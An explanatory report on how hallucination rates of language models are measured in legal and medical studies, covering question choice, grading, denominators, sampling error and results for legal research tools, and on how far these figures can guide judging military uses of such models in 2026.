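# Hallucination rates of language models in law and medicine as a guide to military specialist use

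## Why legal and medical error rates are used to judge military use

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, reply to text with text. Their replies are nearly always fluent, but some are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups measured how often models hallucinate in specialist work, much of it in law and medicine. The models invented court cases, misstated rulings and made up clinical facts. The usual measure is the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers (or, in some studies, of single statements) that contain a hallucination.

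Armed forces now use the same language models as lawyers and doctors, but there is little open research on how well the models perform in military work. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) surveyed the subject for a NATO symposium in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* and found little scientific work on it. People who want to judge a military use therefore tend to rely on error rates from law and medicine. For example, a contractor might offer an intelligence analyst a tool that gives a false answer to one legal question in six. She wants it to summarize a night's intercepted messages and to say whether a certain building is still a command post. Its error rate on her work could be higher or lower than one in six, the natural first guess, because her tool may run on a newer model than the one in the legal test, and her questions may be easier than a lawyer's or a good deal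 harder. She may also never find out which answers were wrong, whereas a lawyer usually can.

### How a model answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the user's prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The n-th token therefore comes from a distribution Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) that depends on all the tokens before it. These probabilities come from training, which optimises the model over a very large body of text. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains this process for lawyers before testing four models on American case law.

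No step in this loop looks up a fact. Suppose someone asks which judge wrote the opinion in an obscure appeal of 1974. If the training text discussed the case often, the right name will have a high probability. If the case came up once or never, the model still assigns probabilities to names, and will probably rank judges who sat on that court in those years highest. It then produces a well-formed sentence with a plausible name, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the name is correct. Developers can train a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know, but the loop does not do this by itself.

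Chance also plays a part, though a smaller one than people often suppose. A setting called temperature controls how readily the model passes over the most probable token for a less probable one. Johansson and Riihonen saw this kind of variation when they asked Microsoft's Copilot on two different days which military documents it could usefully summarise, and got two different lists. At temperature zero, the model in principle always picks the most probable token and gives the same answer every time. Dahl and colleagues ran most of their tests at zero and still found hallucinations in 58 to 88% of answers, depending on the model. They also cite a proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a model which gives every possible token some positive probability must hallucinate at least some of the time. The proof does not establish whether the rate for a given job is one in six or one in six thousand.

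The answer about the judge is closed-book, meaning that the model gives it from training alone, without consulting documents. The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents, such as federal court decisions, for the passages that best match the question. The program adds these passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them, normally with references. The loop is the same as before, but the right name is now in the text that the model is continuing, which makes that name far more probable.

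Retrieval should help, but it also introduces new errors. The search may return the wrong case, or one that a later court overruled. The model may misread a passage or fill a gap in it from training. It may also give a misgrounded answer, in which a correct statement is attached to a source that does not support it. Misgrounding is a nuisance for a lawyer, who must cite authority, and perhaps worse for an analyst, whose readers weigh a claim by its source. An analyst's tool will nearly always need documents in the prompt, because new intercepts are not in the model's training text. A closed-book error rate from a legal study is therefore a poor starting point for judging such a tool, and the error rate of a legal retrieval tool is a somewhat better one.

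### Three meanings of "hallucination"

There is no agreed definition of the word, and Dahl and colleagues separate three things that people mean by it.

An answer can conflict with the prompt, as when a lawyer pastes in a judicial opinion, asks for a summary and gets one that misdescribes what the court decided. Dahl and colleagues call this "closed-domain" hallucination. The term is easy to confuse with "closed-book", which means nearly the opposite, that the model answers without a document in the prompt.

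An answer can also depart from the training text. One example is a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that nevertheless gives the real name of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The name is correct, but nothing in the model's training text supports it. Lawyers may not mind this kind of departure, since an analogy that appears nowhere in the training text can make a good argument.

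Lastly, an answer can conflict with the facts of the world, regardless of what the prompt and the training text contained. Dahl and colleagues measured only this kind of hallucination, because courts in a common-law system are bound by earlier decisions, and a lawyer who misstates one has lost the basis for the argument. From here on, "hallucination" without a further label has this meaning. It includes misgrounded answers, because a claim that a document supports a statement is itself a claim about the world and can be false.

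Dahl and colleagues point out that an answer faithful to its prompt will repeat any error the prompt contains. A legal test can mostly avoid this problem because the records behind it are sound and the researchers choose what goes into the prompt. Intelligence files, however, contain some information that is out of date and some that an adversary planted. Suppose an old file lists a building as a barracks, but the building has since become a clinic. A model that summarises the file accurately is faithful to its prompt but tells the analyst something false. Whoever scores the tool must then decide whether to attribute the error to the model or to the file, and a single hallucination rate does not distinguish between them.

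### Why law and medicine supply the numbers

Measuring a hallucination rate requires ground truth, meaning independently known right answers to compare with the model's. American case law provides many such answers because public records show whether a case exists, which court decided it and who wrote the opinion. Dahl and colleagues could therefore question each model about a random sample of federal cases and check the replies. Medicine has patients' charts, drug labels and examination questions with answer keys. Some errors cannot be found by checking these sources, such as when a summary gets every detail right but misses the point of the ruling or the diagnosis. Both professions have many licensed experts who can grade such answers.

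Lawyers and doctors can be held liable for errors, which gives researchers a reason to measure how often language models make them. A Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions over a brief with fictional citations from ChatGPT, and Chief Justice John Roberts discussed hallucinations in his 2023 report on the federal judiciary. Dahl and colleagues think new forms of tort liability (civil claims for harm) are likely to follow. A doctor who acts on an invented dosage can face a malpractice suit. In court, opposing lawyers also look for bad citations, which is checking that researchers don't have to do themselves.

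Error rates in military use are hard to establish because the records are secret or were never made, and the people competent to grade an answer hold clearances and seldom publish. The CNN reporter Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders answerable for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. That seems hard to judge without some idea of how often the tool is wrong. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is that nobody checks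 the answer afterwards, and that a force that does not check cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

The civilian figures substitute for missing military ones, but they are biased because researchers measured error where it was easy to measure. This may make the models look more accurate than they are, since developers can most easily improve a model on questions whose answers they can check.

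### What armed forces were doing with these models in 2026

The US Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" on 9 January 2026. In this memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth launched seven projects. GenAI.mil is to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading commercial models at all classification levels. Agent Network is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a poor match between what a system does and what people intend. He ordered metrics for deployment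 speed, usage and mission impact. The closest to a measure of accuracy was a benchmark for "model objectivity", which he tied to ideological tuning. The 30-day target also makes error rates borrowed from law and medicine a weaker guide, because a careful study takes longer than that to run and publish. If the department keeps to its target, a published figure will usually describe a model that the services have already replaced.

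Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has grown quickly. By September 2026, nine months after it opened, 1.7 million people had used it and about half a million were using it nearly every day, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's. The platform offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, largely for office work, and Mazol said the department would also spread frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks. On 13 November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with the mission of enabling an "SI-First" military, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). Experts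 have since urged the office to tell the public more, as it did under its old name, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). NATO has a research group on military uses of language models, and Johansson and Riihonen note that the group's public description lists hallucination among the behaviours of commercial models that are especially unwanted in military work.

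The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, brought language models closer to targeting decisions. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI chief said at the conference covered in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Maven is Palantir software that merges data streams and intelligence and speeds up targeting. Language models are only one component of it, so the 13,000 figure is not a count of language-model answers. Just before the war, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over limits on use. The military still used Claude in the opening attack, despite a new government-wide ban, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The Pentagon later moved Maven from Claude to other models, and Maven's users have since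 worked with ChatGPT and Grok, according to officials in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Accounts differ on what the models did. Lyngaas's sources say that Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Pentagon's technology chief told CBS News that its uses included document synthesis and logistics, and Hegseth told senators that humans make the lethal decisions. There is even less evidence on errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports a case of a chatbot misidentifying the cargo of a Chinese ship. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, according to O'Connor. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI, while Lyngaas found it unclear whether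 AI had played any part. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

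## How a hallucination rate is calculated

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to commercial legal research tools, and two of the tools hallucinated on 17% of the questions. This is close to the contractor's figure of one false answer in six. To calculate such a rate, researchers choose questions, run the system, decide what counts as an error, grade the answers and divide the errors by a total. Each step involves a choice, and a different reasonable choice can halve or double the measured rate for the same system.

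### Choosing the questions

Researchers can sample questions from real material or write questions that are likely to provoke errors. Dahl and colleagues drew federal cases at random, so their rate describes the average case in the court records. Lawyers presumably ask about well-known cases more often than obscure ones, and the models did better on well-known cases, so the rate for lawyers' everyday questions may be lower.

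Magesh and colleagues made their question set hard on purpose because vendors had advertised that their tools avoided hallucinations. It has 80 general research questions, 70 on law that differs between courts or has recently changed, 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not keep only the ones that the tools got wrong. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask the tools, and the researchers write that their rate does not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday legal use.

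Some test builders select for difficulty more directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tried their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the final set hard. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning to provoke hallucinations. Hard sets are good for comparing models, since all good models have rates near zero on an easy set. Rates can differ greatly between easy and hard sets. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models hallucinate about 1% of the time on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, even without web search. On their own test, which covers niche matters in law, medicine, research and coding, the closely related GPT-5.2 had a rate of about 30% with web search.

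The mix of questions in a test can produce such gaps. Suppose a tool gives false answers to 5% of routine questions and 40% of tricky ones. Its rate is 22.5% on a test where half the questions are tricky, but just under 7% in a job where one in twenty is. The realistic mix depends on the job. A lawyer seldom meets a question designed to mislead, but an intelligence analyst works with material that an adversary may have planted for that purpose.

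### Running the system

A published hallucination rate applies to a model in a particular set-up. Fan and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 30% with web search and 60% without. Instructions also affect the rate. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if it was confident. Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4, their general-purpose comparison, not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably produced more answers and more false ones. They also noticed that the commercial tools' responses changed during the study.

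Most tests put each question in a fresh conversation. Fan and colleagues instead had a second model ask follow-up questions, and hallucinations became more frequent in later turns because the tested model built on its own early mistakes. Their test is closer to the work of an analyst who goes through a night's intercepts in one long conversation.

### What counts as an error

Magesh and colleagues score each answer on correctness. If the answer is correct, they also score its grounding, which is how it relates to the sources it cites.

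| Correctness | Grounding | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: contains a false statement | Not scored | Hallucination |
| Correct | Misgrounded: a cited source does not support the statement | Hallucination |
| Correct | Ungrounded: key statements have no citation | Incomplete |
| Correct | Grounded: valid sources support the key statements | Accurate |
| Refusal: no answer, or an irrelevant one | Not scored | Incomplete |

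Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded, and "no" is incorrect.

The rules for assigning these labels also affect the rate. Any false statement makes an answer incorrect, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question. An answer that is true but leaves out part of what the user asked counts as correct. A formal case citation that is off by one year counts as incorrect. A citation of an overruled case counts as misgrounded, although the researchers accept that such a case can still help a lawyer begin their research.

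Magesh and colleagues also use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists do. In computer science, an answer is usually grounded if it follows the documents the system retrieved, even if they were the wrong ones. Magesh and colleagues require the source to be the law that governs the question. An accurate summary of the old file that lists a clinic as a barracks would be an error under their rule, but would pass under the looser one.

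Vendors have used much narrower definitions. According to Magesh and colleagues, one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases, statutes or regulations as hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the LexisNexis tool cited a real case. A vendor and an outside researcher could honestly disagree about whether that answer is a hallucination.

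The meaning of "hallucination" still varies in 2026. On the page announcing its model *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures misleading claims the model makes about its own capabilities, such as what it can do for the user, since the accompanying text describes a test of this kind. The Next Web (2026) reported the two numbers as the model's hallucination rate. A buyer who compared the 4.2% with the 17% for the legal tools would be comparing two different kinds of error.

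### Grading the answers

Someone must then label each answer, and competent people sometimes disagree. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, three people labelled the answers. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, relabelled a random sample of 48 and agreed with the first label on 85.4% of them, or 41 answers. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes the luck:

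κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers.

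Kappa matters most when errors are rare, because percentage agreement alone can then make a weak grading scheme look sound. Suppose two graders each label 10% of answers as hallucinations. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, and they disagree about two thirds of the answers that at least one of them labels a hallucination.

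The fourth labeller disagreed with the first label on 7 of 48 answers, or 15%, which is nearly as large as the 17% hallucination rate. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel in the total, so they affect the rate less than the 15% figure suggests. When the researchers later rechecked every answer they had labelled a hallucination, the results hardly changed.

Human grading is slow, so most large tests use another language model as the grader. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check a little over 120 claims from ten answers, which took around ten hours. The grader that Fan and colleagues built looks up each cited source and reads it. It agreed with the postgraduates' consensus on 97.0% of claims when judging whether the source existed and was correctly described, and on 87.9% when judging whether the source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on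 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The grader was therefore better at catching invented sources than misread ones, which are harder for users to notice.

Elsewhere the results range from very good to poor. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) holds model graders to a kappa of 0.80, the level at which its human graders agreed with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, a model grader reached 0.80 with one person and 0.86 with another, while the two people reached 0.79 with each other. Even so, the model marked every hallucination that the first person marked plus others that this person considered fine, which made up a quarter of the model's total, so its count was a third higher than that person's. It was about 8% higher than the second person's.

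A model that grades medical material well can do poorly when that material is altered. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human graders was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered versions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested models as graders of chatbot answers to people showing signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 depending on the grading model. A majority vote of three models reached 0.74, no better than the best model alone.

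A model grader that works on one kind of material may therefore be unreliable on another, and anyone who uses one in a new field should first compare its grades with human grades in that field. Magesh and colleagues rejected model graders altogether, because models could not reliably tell a court's ruling from its side remarks, and because the evidence of an error was often in a document that the answer did not cite. Statisticians can correct a rate for a grader's known mistakes, but only if people have graded a sample of the same answers.

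### Abstentions and the denominator

After labeling the responses, the researchers still have to choose what to divide by. Suppose a hypothetical tool answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 15 falsely, and abstains on 25. Its developer then adds an instruction to answer only when sure and runs the same questions again.

| | Original instruction | "Answer only when sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
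| False answers | 15 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 25 | 45 |
| False answers ÷ all questions | 15% | 5% |
| False answers ÷ answered questions | 20% | 9% |
| False answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 37.5% | 10% |

The original tool's rate is thus 15%, 20% or 37.5%, and researchers have published all three kinds of figure as a "hallucination rate". *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses all questions as the denominator and states that this rate equals the share of questions answered times the rate among answered questions. For the original tool, that is 0.75 × 20% = 15%. A tool that never answers has a rate of zero over all questions.

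The legal tools Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions, but Practical Law gave far more incomplete answers. When incomplete answers are excluded, the rate is 46% (34 of 74) for Practical Law and 21% (34 of 165) for Lexis.

Jackson and colleagues use the third denominator, which measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test, defines its rate in much the same way. On *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had 26%. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Haiku 16%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave false answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the rate among answered questions was roughly 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku. Haiku abstained much more often,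 but its answers were no more likely to be true.

An analyst reading an answer needs the hallucination rate among answered questions, while her commander, who wants to know how many false statements the tool will add to the files per hundred questions, needs the rate over all questions. Both also need the share of abstentions, because someone else must answer the questions on which the tool abstains.

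### Errors per statement and errors per answer

An answer usually makes several statements, and a rate can count either. Let p be the chance that a single statement is false. The chance that it is true is 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that one false statement makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n statements are true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is therefore

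1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each statement has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 20-statement answer contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance is about 5% for an answer with 5 statements and about 39% for one with 50.

Tools that write longer answers are therefore at a disadvantage when the rate counts answers rather than claims. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research had the highest rate of the three legal tools, and its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues think the length explains part of the difference. OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

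Fan and colleagues count claims in the answers to their legal, medical and research questions, and leave out any claim without a citation. Their 30% is a share of claims, while the 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for Westlaw is a share of answers, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The answers that the two postgraduates checked contained about 12 claims each. If 30% of claims were false, independently of one another, nearly 99% of such answers would contain at least one error.

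In practice, errors are not independent, because a model that misreads a document will often make several false statements about it. For p = 1% and n = 20, the share of answers with an error could be as low as 1%, if every statement in those answers is false, or as high as 20%, if no answer contains more than one error. The formula assumes independence and gives 18%, close to the top of this range, so it tends to overstate how many answers are affected when errors cluster.

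Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found that hallucinations were strongly clustered within answers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions a reporter might ask about a collection of up to 300 documents. Of 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations, about 36 in total. If the errors had been independent, about 24 answers would have contained at least one. The sample is small, and a single author did the grading. For an analyst, clustering means fewer bad answers for the same number of errors, but several false statements in one answer may agree with each other and seem to confirm one another.

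### Sampling error in a test of 200 questions

Even with everything else fixed, another 202 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(r(1 − r)/N), where r is the measured rate and N is the number of questions. For 34 hallucinations in 202 questions, r is 16.8% and the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 12% to 22%. Researchers would need four times as many questions to halve the width of this interval.

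Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to report this kind of precision with every test result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree but show that the usual formula makes the interval too narrow in small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives sensible results for small tests and extreme rates, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 34 in 202, the Wilson interval is 12% to 23%, almost the same as the usual formula gives.

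The difference is much larger for small groups of questions within a test. Lexis+ AI did not hallucinate on any of the 20 questions that asked it to state a legal rule. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tool could never fail on such questions. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%, so the true rate could be almost as high as the tool's rate on the whole test.

These intervals account only for random variation in which questions were chosen, and not for a biased choice of questions, a narrow definition of hallucination or a poor grader, any of which can move the rate by more than five points. They also assume that the questions are independent. If a test asks ten questions about each of twenty documents, a model that misreads one document may get all ten wrong, so the 200 questions carry less information than 200 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that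 even the standard correction for such groups gives unreliable intervals when the test is small. A military test built on one night's intercepts would probably have this problem, because many of its questions would depend on the same few messages.

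## Fabricated cases and misread rulings: the legal measurements

### Direct questions about federal cases

Dahl and colleagues asked so many questions that sampling error hardly matters in their study. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and ran more than 800,000 queries on four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (which they call ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models answered every question closed-book, and the researchers scored most of the answers against databases that record, for example, who wrote each opinion. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%. Abstentions did not count as hallucinations, but the models seldom abstained.

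Press accounts often give the range as 69 to 88%. Those figures come from the first public version of the study, in January 2024, which did not include GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had the lowest rate of the other three models, at 69%. Magesh and colleagues quote the range as 58 to 82%, which matches neither version.

All four models are obsolete, so the rates are out of date. The differences between tasks are still instructive, because the 58% is an average and GPT-4's performance varied widely from task to task. The table gives its hallucination rate, as a share of answers, for eight of the fourteen tasks.

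| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a real case? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
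| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The figures for the central holding are minimums because Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for that question and could count only the answers that contradicted each other.

A hallucination rate means little without knowing how often a guess would be right, and some of the low rates owe little to knowledge of the law. The prompt asking which court had decided a case included the case's citation, and only Supreme Court opinions appear in the *U.S. Reports*, so a citation to that series identified the court. All the cases in the first row were real, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "yes", and the models tended to confirm invented cases too. When asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below, GPT-4 was right about as often as a random guess. It did know something about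 who wrote Supreme Court opinions, despite a hallucination rate of 80%, because more than a hundred justices have served and a random guess would nearly always be wrong.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5 almost never hallucinated when Dahl and colleagues simply asked it for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, but it hallucinated almost every time when they put three worked examples before the same question. This is probably because it declined to quote when simply asked, while the examples led it to produce something that looked like a quotation.

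Across all models and tasks, hallucination rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts, although GPT-4's citation results showed the reverse. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the influential circuits that cover California and New York and worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential, so a court's prominence predicts the rate imperfectly. For Supreme Court cases, the researchers measured prominence by a case's place in the network of citations, and the rate dropped sharply in the most prominent tenth for every model except Llama 2. The rate was lowest for decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and higher for the oldest and newest decisions.

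The wrong answers also followed a pattern. When asked who wrote an opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean, as one would expect from a program that defaults to probable names.

### False premises and misplaced confidence

Someone researching an unfamiliar subject may ask a question that rests on a false premise. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked the models about dissents that the named judge had never written, and about the year in which the Supreme Court overruled decisions it had never overruled. They counted any answer that accepted the premise as a hallucination.

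| Model | Invented dissent, Supreme Court | Invented dissent, courts of appeals | Invented overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Llama 2, the worst model on ordinary questions, scored very well on false-premise questions, but often by replying that the case or the justice did not exist, when both were real. The same tendency badly lowered its score when it was asked whether a case was real. A model that rejects every premise will do well on a test made up only of false premises, so such a test needs some true ones.

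Dahl and colleagues also checked whether the models were at least less sure of themselves when they were wrong. They asked each question ten more times with the temperature set to one, so that the answers could vary, and took the share that agreed with the original answer as the model's confidence. They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

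ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the group's average confidence, and acc_b is the share of its answers that were right. If a model repeats its original answer nine times out of ten on a set of questions, but only half of those answers are right, the gap for that set is 40 percentage points.

The calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. GPT-4 hallucinated least, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than in two weaker models, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so its hallucinations were more likely to mislead. Getting the same answer from GPT-4 several times was weak evidence that the answer was true.

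### Legal research tools with retrieval

Vendors of legal research tools argued that retrieval-augmented generation had largely dealt with these errors. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that in Westlaw it "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested the vendors' claim on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They compared these tools with GPT-4, which was given no documents.

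Forty of the researchers' 202 preregistered questions came unchanged from a bar examination course and an existing legal test. They wrote or adapted the other 162, and they pasted all 202 into the tools' web pages by hand because LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated access. They ran Lexis+ AI, Practical Law and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's tool between 23 and 27 May.

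| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, a general model working without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, more than any of the three tools. But when Practical Law or Westlaw answered, the answer was not significantly more trustworthy than one from GPT-4. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the drop from 43% to 33% gives a rough idea of how much retrieval reduced hallucinations there. The estimate is rough because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge but didn't give Westlaw's tool that instruction.

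Both legal studies tested GPT-4 without giving it documents. Its hallucination rate was 58% on Dahl and colleagues' questions and 43% on Magesh and colleagues'. The model versions and grading differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Dahl and colleagues asked about cases drawn at random from the law reports, many of them obscure, whereas Magesh and colleagues asked mainly about legal rules, which many texts discuss.

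The errors were spread across different kinds of question. The rates were slightly higher for law that depends on the court or the date, but they were also high for general research, which is what the vendors sell these tools for. Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions. One asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate a person's right to due process. Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can do so but negligent interference can't, and it cited cases for both points. GPT-4 also corrected many of the false premises, only months after Dahl and colleagues had found that an earlier version accepted most of the false premises in their test. The two tests used different kinds of false premise, though, so the model may have improved less than it appears.

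### Real cases cited for the opposite of what they held

The tools rarely invented cases. More often they cited a real case but misstated it, and sometimes they reported the opposite of what the court had decided. Magesh and colleagues give two examples of how this happens.

*Robers v. United States* was a mortgage fraud case that the Supreme Court decided in 2014. A person convicted of fraud must repay what the victim lost, less the value of "any part" of the property that the victim gets back. The banks in the case had lent money and then taken over the houses that secured the loans. The Court held that receiving the houses did not count as getting back part of the property, because the property the banks had lost was money. Westlaw's tool answered that receiving the collateral does count as a return of "any part" of the loan, and it cited *Robers* as establishing this. The tool had found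 the right case, issue and statutory phrase, but a lawyer who relied on its answer would have told a court the reverse of what the Supreme Court had held.

In the other example, Lexis+ AI described a new section of Missouri law that makes unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The Missouri Supreme Court's opinion in that case describes the section, but then strikes down the legislation that contained it. Lexis+ AI left out the ruling, so a reader would have thought the section was in force.

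Software that only checks whether a cited case exists would pass both answers. Software that compares the answer with the cited text might also pass the Missouri one, because the opinion does contain a description of the law. To find the error, someone has to read on to the ruling. Judicial opinions contain many statements that the court doesn't endorse, such as the parties' arguments, the decision under appeal and the statute under challenge. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. An intelligence analyst may likewise set out a source's claim at length in a report before explaining why it is probably false.

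The tools hallucinated for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's retrieved documents with its answer and assigned one or more likely causes to each hallucination. For Lexis+ AI, poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations and faulty reasoning to 28%. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated term. For Westlaw's tool, poor retrieval contributed to 20% and faulty reasoning to 61%. It often retrieved useful documents but misread them. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool.

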